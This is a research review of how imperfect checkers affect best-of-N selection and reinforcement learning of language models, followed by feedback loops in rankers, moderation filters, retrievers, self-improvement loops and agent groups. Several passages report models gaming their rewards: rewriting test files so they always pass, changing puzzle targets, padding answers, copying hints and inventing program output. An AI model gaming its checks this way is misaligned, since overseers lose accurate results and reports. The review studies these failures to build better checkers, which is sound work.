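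### Setting a limit on the number of samples

A second remedy is to stop sampling earlier. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores as they arrive and treat the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers' scores. If the lower-scoring curve is wider, they estimate the number of samples after which accuracy starts to fall, and stop once they have passed it. Where one reward model's accuracy fell with more samples, this rule beat ordinary best-of-N and used fewer samples. Elsewhere it did not improve accuracy. Because the formula is unreliable for small n, the rule never stops before 32 samples, so it would miss the peak at five samples in the worked example.

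Gui and colleagues instead audit the reward model with answers already known to be right or wrong. On half of the data, they check whether the top-scoring answers are right less often than average. If so, they choose the N that works best there and test it on the other half. Compared with always drawing 32 answers, capping N this way raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. A form of soft best-of-N raised it by 9.2 and 0.7 points. The audit's main advantage is identifying which reward model is failing on which task. It can't be used to assess any N larger than the number of answers examined.

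### Spending on checking instead of sampling

Once a resampling system is near its ceiling, only a better generator or a better checker can improve it. With p at 0.05, reducing f from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 34% to 51%, and reducing it to 0.01 raises it to 84%.

Asking more judges reduces f only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a language model acting as judge with a majority vote over nine calls, drawing on eight different judges. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the vote accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call, and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers there fooled at least six of the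 eight judges, so the vote mostly confirmed those errors.

Stricter checking can also backfire when there are few answers to choose from. In data from a software agent that fixes bugs, a checker with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt, because it rejected correct fixes and had no alternatives. A strict threshold became worthwhile with four or more attempts.

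The best division of effort depends on the task, so Iyengar proposes a method, SPLIT, that uses a small batch of labeled problems to estimate how hard they are, how often the checker errs and how much its errors overlap. It then chooses the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking for a given budget. On new problems, SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Even without these estimates, a system that returns any accepted answer can save by stopping at the first one, because drawing more cannot make the returned answer more likely to be right. In a simulation on programming problems, this cut spending by 5% to 25% with about the same success.

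Checking can also focus on the steps of an answer where the outcome is most in doubt. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that this approach beat best-of-N and majority voting on mathematics problems with the same number of calls to the checker. The gains disappeared on the hardest problems, where the model often failed to propose any correct next step.

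## Training a model against an imperfect checker

Best-of-N does not change the model and can make an error at most N times as common. Training on a checker's verdicts does change the model, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts can become more common with each round of training on similar questions. After hundreds of rounds, an error that the model almost never made at first can appear in nearly every answer.

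### How a rare error grows

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. In each round, the model writes a group of answers to a question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the formula that a widely used algorithm, GRPO, applies to each answer:

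adjustmentᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an adjustment of +1.7, whether it is right or wrong, and each rejected one gets −0.6. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

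Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Another 1% of the time, it gives one particular wrong answer that the checker accepts, and the remaining 79% of the time it gives wrong answers that the checker rejects. In the simplest account of training, each round doubles the odds of every accepted answer relative to every rejected one.

| Rounds of training | Right answer | Accepted error | Rejected answers |
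|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0% | 79% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.7% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 5 | 85% | 4.3% | 11% |
| 10 | 95% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

The accepted error becomes nearly five times as common because the rejected answers disappear, but it still makes up one in 21 accepted answers, as it did at the start. Resampling until an answer passes would give the same mixture. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this behavior a filter and uses it as a baseline. The filter describes the end point of a common form of training that penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior.

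Ordinary training differs from the filter because a model samples its common answers more often and so reinforces them more. Suppose that on a harder question, 2% of the model's answers are right at first, 10% make an error that the checker misses, and 88% are rejected. If the model trains on this question alone, in small steps, the error will make up 91% of its answers by the time the checker accepts 93% of them, and the right answer will still make up about 2%. If the first two starting figures were swapped, the right answer would reach 91% instead. A missed error is therefore most dangerous on questions that the model rarely gets right.

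### Evidence that training tolerates checker errors

Li and colleagues describe two competing accounts in 2026 research. In one, training works well despite an imperfect checker, and any reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task) was already present in the model before training. In the other, training amplifies a small initial amount of hacking.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a mid-sized open model, on MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. They reversed all of the checker's verdicts on each group of answers with a set probability, and redrew these errors every time a question came up. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's test score late in training was within 1 percentage point of its score with correct verdicts. With 30% reversed, it lost about 2 points, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These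 estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The reason for this tolerance is simple. Reversing every verdict in a group exactly reverses the adjustments, so if A is the correct adjustment and p is the probability of a reversal, the average adjustment is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At 20%, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of the normal strength. At 50%, the errors cancel the signal completely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends this analysis to checkers whose two error rates differ. If a checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of right ones, the outcome depends on

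J = 1 − f − m

which is the difference between the average reward for a right answer and for a wrong one. When J is positive, noise mainly changes the speed of learning. When it is zero the model learns nothing, and when it is negative wrong answers take over.

Real test suites don't err at random, since a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors by training two versions of a small programming model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with five runs of each. One version earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the version trained on the original tests was earning 8.4 points more reward. But on tasks neither version had trained on, it scored only 0.2 points lower when graded by the extra tests, and a gap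 above 0.75 points was unlikely.

The accepted errors also did not spread. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, as the filter model predicts. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. By Zhang's count, about half of the accepted errors were actually wrong programs, and the rest had other causes, such as faults in the extra tests. Two other small models gave similar results, but longer training or larger models might not.

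### Evidence that training amplifies a small seed

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle they could cheat on. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that holds the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. It can earn its reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers separately checked whether the model had really solved the puzzle, and never used that check in training.

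Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 15,599 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, so the models were also trained on the fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. Six models that had not learned to hack without this fine-tuning then began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation, and their ability to solve the puzzles collapsed.

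The other four hacked much less, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. A seed was not always necessary either, since two of the eight models in the initial tests learned to cheat without one. But the seed probably influenced how a model cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without a seed changed the target.

More cheating examples generally led to faster or more frequent hacking. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples from 5% to 20% in sets of 2,000. Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking about 19% of the time with the smallest share and roughly half the time with the larger ones. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with every share, but got there sooner when the share was higher.

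In a simple simulation, Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026) varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. When half were wrong, accuracy fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising. The reward rose in all three cases. Accuracy is the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are right, so it can fall while acceptance and reward rise. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%, accuracy falls from 42% to 40%.

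The same thing happened, much more severely, with a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This is close to a worst case, because copying the hint was far easier than doing the task.

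### Random errors and repeated errors

An obvious way to reconcile these results is that random errors cancel out, while a model learns systematic ones. If a checker errs at random, a wrong answer that is rewarded once will probably not be rewarded the next time, so right answers still earn more on average. If the error is systematic, the same wrong answer is rewarded every time. A checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.99, which looks excellent. But if that 1% is always the same mistake, the mistake earns as much as a right answer, and the checker's rewards don't steer the model away from it.

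In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on sums with decimal numbers, changing only the checker's errors. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to use other formats. The researchers also made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, kept doing the arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. With "python", it learned to write code it could not run and to invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

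The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Some checkers that made very few errors at the start still caused training to collapse. Egashira and colleagues also compared checkers that accepted near misses. Training could collapse when the accepted wrong answers lay unevenly around the right one. A checker that accepted wrong answers symmetrically around the right one made strictly more errors but caused only a plateau, probably because aiming away from the right answer earned the model no extra reward.

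The distinction between random and systematic errors matters, but there are exceptions on both sides. Random errors can do lasting damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of verdicts on individual answers, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Individual reversals change which answers in a group look best. Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in one case at 30% random errors, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

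Zhang's results show that systematic errors don't always spread. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model never exploited a trigger word that worked only half the time. They conclude that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once studies are sorted by the type of error, and that the harm depends mainly on whether a model can find an error and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The conclusion is also of limited use unless someone can predict which errors a model will exploit.

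### Errors that work on many questions

Li and colleagues propose one way to tell. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so a reward for a wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give that answer on others. Where the checker rejects it, training pushes it back down. Let V be the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts, and let u be the share of questions on which it accepts a particular wrong answer. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer gets an adjustment of 1 − V and a rejected one gets −V. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every question, the average push is

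u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the checker accepts 60% of all answers, an error that passes on 80% of questions will tend to grow, and one that passes on 10% will tend to shrink. As the overall acceptance rate, V, rises during training, the same error can grow at first and shrink later. The formula covers only one of several influences on the model, so it indicates whether an error is likely to grow or shrink, but not by how much.

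To test the idea, the researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so its error rate never changed. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when every problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% were wrong when all 64 shared one.

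The 16.0% is an average over ten very different runs, and the share of errors fell in five of them. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the share rose by 66 percentage points when all the problems had the same wrong answer. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether problems had the same wrong answer, which is strong evidence for their explanation. But with very large training steps, even errors specific to one problem grew.

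This could explain why Zhang's results differed so much from those of Khalifa and colleagues. An incorrect program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless on the next task, while rewriting the test file works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured u in either experiment. Their theory suggests that the MBPP errors should have become rarer, but their rate stayed level. It also does not explain why Llama 3.1 8B did not use a trick that worked on every puzzle.

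If the hypothesis holds for large models, it changes which errors are worth fixing first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from their checker, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equal. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared left the model 8 points more accurate than removing scattered errors, and the gap grew to 38 points when training took larger steps.

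### Degrading an exact checker in seven ways

Outside mathematics and programming, researchers can rarely compute the true score, so they cannot tell how far a checker departs from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where they can. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model must name the features that decided the outcome. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers degraded the exact checker in seven ways and trained a model against each version. The model's true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

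| What the checker did | True score after training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored exactly | 0.84, 0.91 | Improved |
| Rewarded any list of features that was enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 | Padded its lists |
| Rewarded relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones | 0.69 | Padded its lists |
| Checked only whether the answer said "allow" or "block" correctly | 0.71 | Almost stopped learning |
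| Misread each feature 15% of the time, at random | 0.68, 0.65 | Learned little of use |
| Applied rules with one missing | 0.88, 0.84 | Improved |
| Confused related features | 0.84, 0.81 | Improved |
| Relied on a language model as judge | 0.87 | Improved |

The model padded its answers with features that didn't matter, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Listing all ten features is always enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to name more of them. In one case it named eight when only three mattered. In the first of these runs, the score from the degraded checker rose to 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. When the checker checked only the verdict, nearly every answer passed, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no adjustment.

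The checker with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, but this did no harm because training depends on comparisons within a group, and the checker still ranked better explanations above worse ones. The random misreadings were more damaging than the 15% rate suggests, because with ten features about 80% of the explanations contained at least one.

Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes by measuring, before training, how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. Checkers that scored too high did more damage than equally error-prone ones that scored too low. This pattern held when the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model, but the size of the damage changed. In the repeat runs, rewarding any sufficient list lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the causes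 they tested accounted for the difference.

### What each kind of error costs

A checker that rejects right answers mostly slows learning. Suppose a model gets a question right 5% of the time and writes eight answers per round. With a perfect checker, 34% of rounds give the model a right answer to learn from. If the checker rejects 40% of right answers, 22% do. The model may also change its style to suit the checker. Gupta and Joshi mention models that switched to Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English. Some of the loss can be permanent. In one study they cite, fixing a mathematics checker that rejected right answers raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

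When the checker accepts a wrong answer, training rewards the model for producing it. In Zhang's experiments, in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra, stricter tests. Everything the model learned from those groups favored programs that failed these tests.

When errors are random, wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances do similar amounts of harm, and researchers disagree about which is worse. Gupta and Joshi report a programming experiment in which the final score was 20.8 without errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics problems that found wrongful rejections more damaging. The difference is large when a model can exploit the errors. A wrongful rejection discourages a particular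 behavior, but if the model can reproduce a wrongful acceptance, it can learn to do that instead of the task.

Rules that compare a final answer with an answer key rarely accept wrong answers but reject many right ones, while language models acting as judges tend to accept too many wrong ones. A team that replaces strict rules with a judge to avoid slow learning may therefore teach the model the wrong thing. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a judge gave credit to phrases that merely introduce an argument, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:".

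### Fuzzing a checker before training

Software testers use fuzzing, which feeds a program many awkward inputs, to find the ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to checkers. It takes good answers to tasks with known solutions and alters them in specific ways, for example by mentioning the right number and then concluding with a different one. The checker and a stricter reference version both grade every altered answer. When the checker accepts an answer that the reference rejects, someone examines the case, adds a missing rule, and runs the test again with new alterations.

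Ray tested checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs. They accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs. The mathematics checker took the first number it found in an answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. In 94 of 100 trials, choosing at random from a pool of prepared answers found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two attempts, so a model in training could encounter such a bug almost immediately. The strict checkers accepted no wrong answers, but Ray had designed them with the same kinds of mistake in mind.

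Existing tools gave less dramatic results. One open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter alternative accepted no wrong answers and rejected no right ones, but it could not parse 24 of the 100 test cases, compared with 10 for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong commands only because it could not parse any of them. A fuzzing test therefore also needs right answers in unusual forms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted 54% to 95% of answers equivalent to the correct one.

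Fuzzing with prepared alterations finds only the kinds of mistake that someone thought of. Zhang instead sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute and predicted well which tasks would reward errors during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the rewarded errors.

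Even a careful check can become less reliable as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to detect such a problem. If two tasks have the same questions and the same checker, but in one of them some accepted answers are wrong, training produces identical records for both. Telling them apart requires outside information about which answers are right. In the digit task, when the researchers labeled a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the labels to push the model away from errors, 95.2% of its answers were correct after training, instead of 2.2%.

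## Feedback loops that return errors to the system

Training on a checker's verdicts creates a feedback loop, a path by which a system's outputs alter its own later inputs or training data. Other loops run through the people who use the system, the web pages it searches, or the other AI agents it works with. In each loop, an error that gets through once can come back and make further errors more likely.

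### When a loop makes errors grow

An error grows if each pass around the loop adds more of it than correction removes. Suppose every existing error produces a new ones per pass, on average, while correction removes a fraction d of the existing ones. Then

errors after a pass = (1 + a − d) × errors before it

With a at 0.3 and d at 0.1, errors increase by 20% per pass and double in about four passes. With a at 0.1 and d at 0.3, errors shrink by 20% per pass.

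A loop can do harm even below this threshold, because most systems also receive new errors from outside. If u new errors arrive on every pass and d is larger than a, the total settles at u/(d − a). With ten new errors per pass and d at 0.3, the total settles at about 33 without a loop, 50 when a is 0.1, and 200 when a is 0.25. In the last case, the total stops growing but is still about six times what it would be without the loop.

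Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a version of this condition for groups of AI agents, which are language models that work on a shared task and read one another's messages. A false claim held by a few agents will spread at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the probability that a false claim in one agent's message leads a given reader to rely on it in the next round, and δ is the probability that an agent relying on the claim drops it. A is a grid of ones and zeros that records which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly these connections keep a message circulating. If every agent reads every other, ρ(A) is one less than the number of agents. For a coordinator with three workers that communicate only with it, ρ(A) is √3, or about 1.7.

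In one group chat of four agents, the researchers estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10. Since ρ(A) is 3, the left side is 0.78, far above 0.10. If one agent starts with the false claim, the full model predicts that the share relying on it will rise from 25% to 42% after one round, 57% after two and 80% after five. Growth slows because fewer agents remain to be persuaded. The observed final share was 76%, but the researchers had fitted β and δ to the same runs, so this is not an independent test.

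The condition does not cover a one-way chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth. An error can still spread down the chain, although it needs a loop to keep growing. When Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless code word at the start of a five-agent chain, it reached 92% of the agents on average. They describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

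### Rankers that learn from the clicks they cause

A ranker's training data come mostly from items it ranked high enough to be shown. An item it ranked low gets few clicks because few people see it, and a ranker retrained on those clicks can treat the lack of views as a lack of interest.

The best-known early model of this problem comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), which describes software that sends patrols to two neighborhoods in proportion to the crimes on record in each. The patrols then add every crime they find to the record. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 20% of the time in neighborhood A and 10% of the time in B, and each neighborhood starts with ten recorded crimes. A fair allocation would send two thirds of the patrols to A. But A's record grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so by the time B has 100 recorded crimes,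 A has 1,000. A then receives 91% of the patrols, and its share keeps rising toward 100%.

The proposed remedy is to give less weight to crimes found where patrols were already likely to go. If the software records each crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent elsewhere, the effect of extra visits cancels out and the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues applied similar reasoning to recommendations in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), allowing that seeing a topic may change a person's interest in it. They called a system degenerate if a user's interests drift without limit from where they began. In their analysis, showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed the drift.

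A feed ranker is less vulnerable to the policing problem if it predicts the probability of a click per view instead of counting clicks. When such a ranker overestimates a post's appeal, it shows the post, people ignore it, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Underestimates last longer because hardly anyone sees those posts. But training on clicks cannot correct for the difference between what attracts people and what is good for them. The false bank rumor does attract replies, so every reply confirms the ranker's prediction, and retraining makes the ranker better at finding similar posts.

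Meta's ad system formed a loop of this kind when it showed more scam ads to people who had clicked on one. Suppose each click brings 20 extra scam ads. Someone who clicks on 3% of them will make 0.6 further clicks for each earlier one, so the loop dies out. Someone who clicks on 6% will make 1.2, so the loop continues until something else stops it. The loop can therefore sustain itself for the most trusting users even if it dies out for most people. Meta's documents do not establish how strongly clicks influenced later ads, so it is unclear whether the loop sustained itself for any real users.

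### Filters that learn from user reports

A platform can train its moderation model on user reports. The model then learns mainly about harm that somebody objected to. Some harmful posts, such as recruitment material in an extremist group, reach mostly people who welcome them and don't want to report them.

This is a case of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named in a 2017 paper. Their main example was bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court cannot observe whether that person would have committed another crime while awaiting trial, so its records contain this outcome only for defendants who were released.

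Suppose a platform has 1,000 scam posts and 1,000 recruitment posts, each with 1,000 views. If 2% of viewers report a scam but only 0.02% report a recruitment post, the average scam gets 20 reports and the average recruitment post gets 0.2. If the platform labels a post harmful after three reports, it will label nearly all the scams and about one of the recruitment posts. A filter trained on these labels might catch 95% of scams and 10% of recruitment posts, for a recall of 52.5%. But if the platform tests the filter only on posts it labeled harmful this way, recall will appear to be about 95%.

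The ranker can widen the gap. X's negative weight on predicted reports steers each post away from the people most likely to report it. This protects those readers, but it also reduces the number of reports a filter could learn from.

The evidence supports only part of this account. Some harms clearly do circulate among willing participants. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) divides online child sexual abuse into seven patterns. When offenders exchange images, nobody in the conversation has a reason to report it, whereas a warning could prompt a child who is being groomed to report the conversation. Levy and Robinson also caution against treating report totals as a measure of harm. An American clearinghouse received 29.4 million reports in 2021, and many seem to have come from people sharing an image in disgust or as a misguided joke.

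The claim that a filter trained on reports becomes weaker against harmful posts that users welcome rather than report is inferred from how such training works. The Twitter audit found that the platform removed scams far more reliably than hateful tweets, which is consistent with the claim, but scams may just be easier to recognize. A platform could test the claim by having people label a random sample of posts and comparing the filter's recall on reported and unreported ones.

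### Generators that adapt to their audience

Generators also change when an audience rewards some of their outputs more than others. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each reader from a different character description. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Finally, GPT-4o judged how often the outputs were false or harmful.

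The most striking result was that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Posts from the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of contests with posts from the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie, while the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The models produced disinformation even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

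Other combinations gave very different results. With the same training method, disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 28.9%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Qwen's disinformation then rose by 77.4%, and Llama's fell by 3.4%. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language rose more consistently, for both models, both training methods and both audiences. Some of these increases were small compared with the variation between repeated measurements, and the average share of sales pitches with misleading claims never exceeded 4%.

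The simulated readers saw the competing posts but not the article, so they had little chance to notice an invented detail. In terms of the growth condition, the experiment had almost no correction. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognize fabrication and penalize it. But the gain in persuasiveness, at least, extended beyond the simulation. In their test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

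The experiment also covers only one pass through the training data, so it does not show whether disinformation would keep growing with repeated training. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgments against human ones on only 20 examples of each behavior, which is too few to tell how much of a rate between 2% and 5% comes from GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Search systems that favor AI-written text

Retrievers find passages for search engines and chatbots, and some do this by matching lists of numbers, as X's Phoenix does. Several studies have found that retrievers of this kind tend to rank AI-rewritten passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. This could create a feedback loop in which writers and chatbots rely on the highest-ranked passages, more new text resembles AI writing, and developers train later retrievers on that text.

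*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai et al., 2025) attributed the preference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. When Llama 2 rewrote documents with varying amounts of randomness, the less random versions were more predictable and received higher relevance scores. A statistical method intended to separate predictability from meaning found that predictability had a significant effect of this kind in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. The paper concluded that the bias was inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models.

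In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) point to the training data instead. They trained the same retrievers on different texts, then gave each one a collection containing both the human and the AI-rewritten version of every passage. The table gives the results for a retriever called Contriever on a set of questions called NQ320K.

| Final stage of training | Right human passage ranked first | Right AI-rewritten passage ranked first |
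|---|---|---|
| No labeled examples | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from NQ320K | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| AI-rewritten passages from NQ320K | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Xion and Nejdl's preference score is the gap between the two columns as a percentage of their average. It was +96.4, in favor of human text, after training on human passages and −49.7 after training on the AI-rewritten ones. However, one of the four retrievers still favored human passages from NQ320K after training on their AI versions. On a collection of scientific claims, training on human text did not consistently produce a preference for it.

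*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of MS MARCO. Across 14 datasets, the five retrievers trained mainly on examples labeled for relevance almost always favored AI text, while eight others had mixed preferences. In MS MARCO, passages labeled relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest and to contain slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will therefore rank AI text higher, even if its training data contained none.

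Neither trait alone explains much of the preference. Huang and colleagues found correlations of about −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and relevance scores. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that the more predictable version of a passage scored higher about half the time or less. The evidence that training can create the preference is much stronger than the evidence that any particular trait explains it.

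The loop itself remains an inference, because these experiments used fixed collections rather than a changing web. A preference for AI text also spreads errors only if that text is less accurate, and the rewritten passages were meant to preserve the original meaning. But the effect of training data suggests how such a loop could strengthen. As AI text becomes more common on the web, developers who train retrievers on unfiltered web text will use more of it, and those retrievers may then favor it more.

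### Systems that keep their best-measured changes

Some AI systems try to improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions, testing each change on a small set of questions, and keeping it if the score rises. Each choice is subject to the optimizer's curse, and the chosen version becomes the starting point for the next round.

Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by 5 points, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 5 points. A change will still appear to help 16% of the time, and those changes will show an average gain of 2.6 points. After 20 proposals, each tested on new questions, a system that keeps the changes that appear to help will on average have lost about 16 points of accuracy while recording a gain of about 8.

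In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) prove that this kind of decline is possible. In their experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and they measured true accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. The first rewrite often helped, because the original instruction was only one sentence long. After that, 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

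When the loop chose among rewrites using 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than true accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points higher using 256 questions. One lucky answer on a 16-question test adds 6 points, so such errors are unsurprising. Two established tools for optimizing instructions had the same problem with 16 questions. GEPA overstated its gains by 26 points and MIPROv2 by 7.

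The overestimate grew fastest in the early rounds. With 16 questions, measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points for changes accepted in the first round and 5.2 points for later changes that replaced an earlier winner. A likely reason is that these loops, like most such systems, reused the same test questions, so a later change had to beat a version that won partly by luck on the very questions where it was lucky. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause. Lock-in could make a loop reject real improvements, though they found few late rewrites that were clearly better than the version in use.

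The predicted decline in true accuracy appeared in exploratory runs but not in Hu and Tang's preregistered main study. Errors accumulated mainly in the system's record of its own progress. Those errors can still cause harm if a team relies on the record to decide whether to release the system.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve results over whole runs. Larger test sets increased the true gain on one task but not on another. Testing the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

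### Agents that repeat one another's errors

When several agents work together, one agent can use another's mistake as a source. Xie and colleagues tested this in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and recorded which agents came to rely on it. In five frameworks every agent eventually did, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Some of the groups included an agent assigned to review the work.

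The error behind these results was in the agents' instructions, which agents tend to treat as true. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim through an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final product. The main exception was one framework on mathematics and logic problems, where the claim affected the final product 47% of the time. Agents evidently reject many errors, and the danger is greatest when a false statement looks like part of the assignment.

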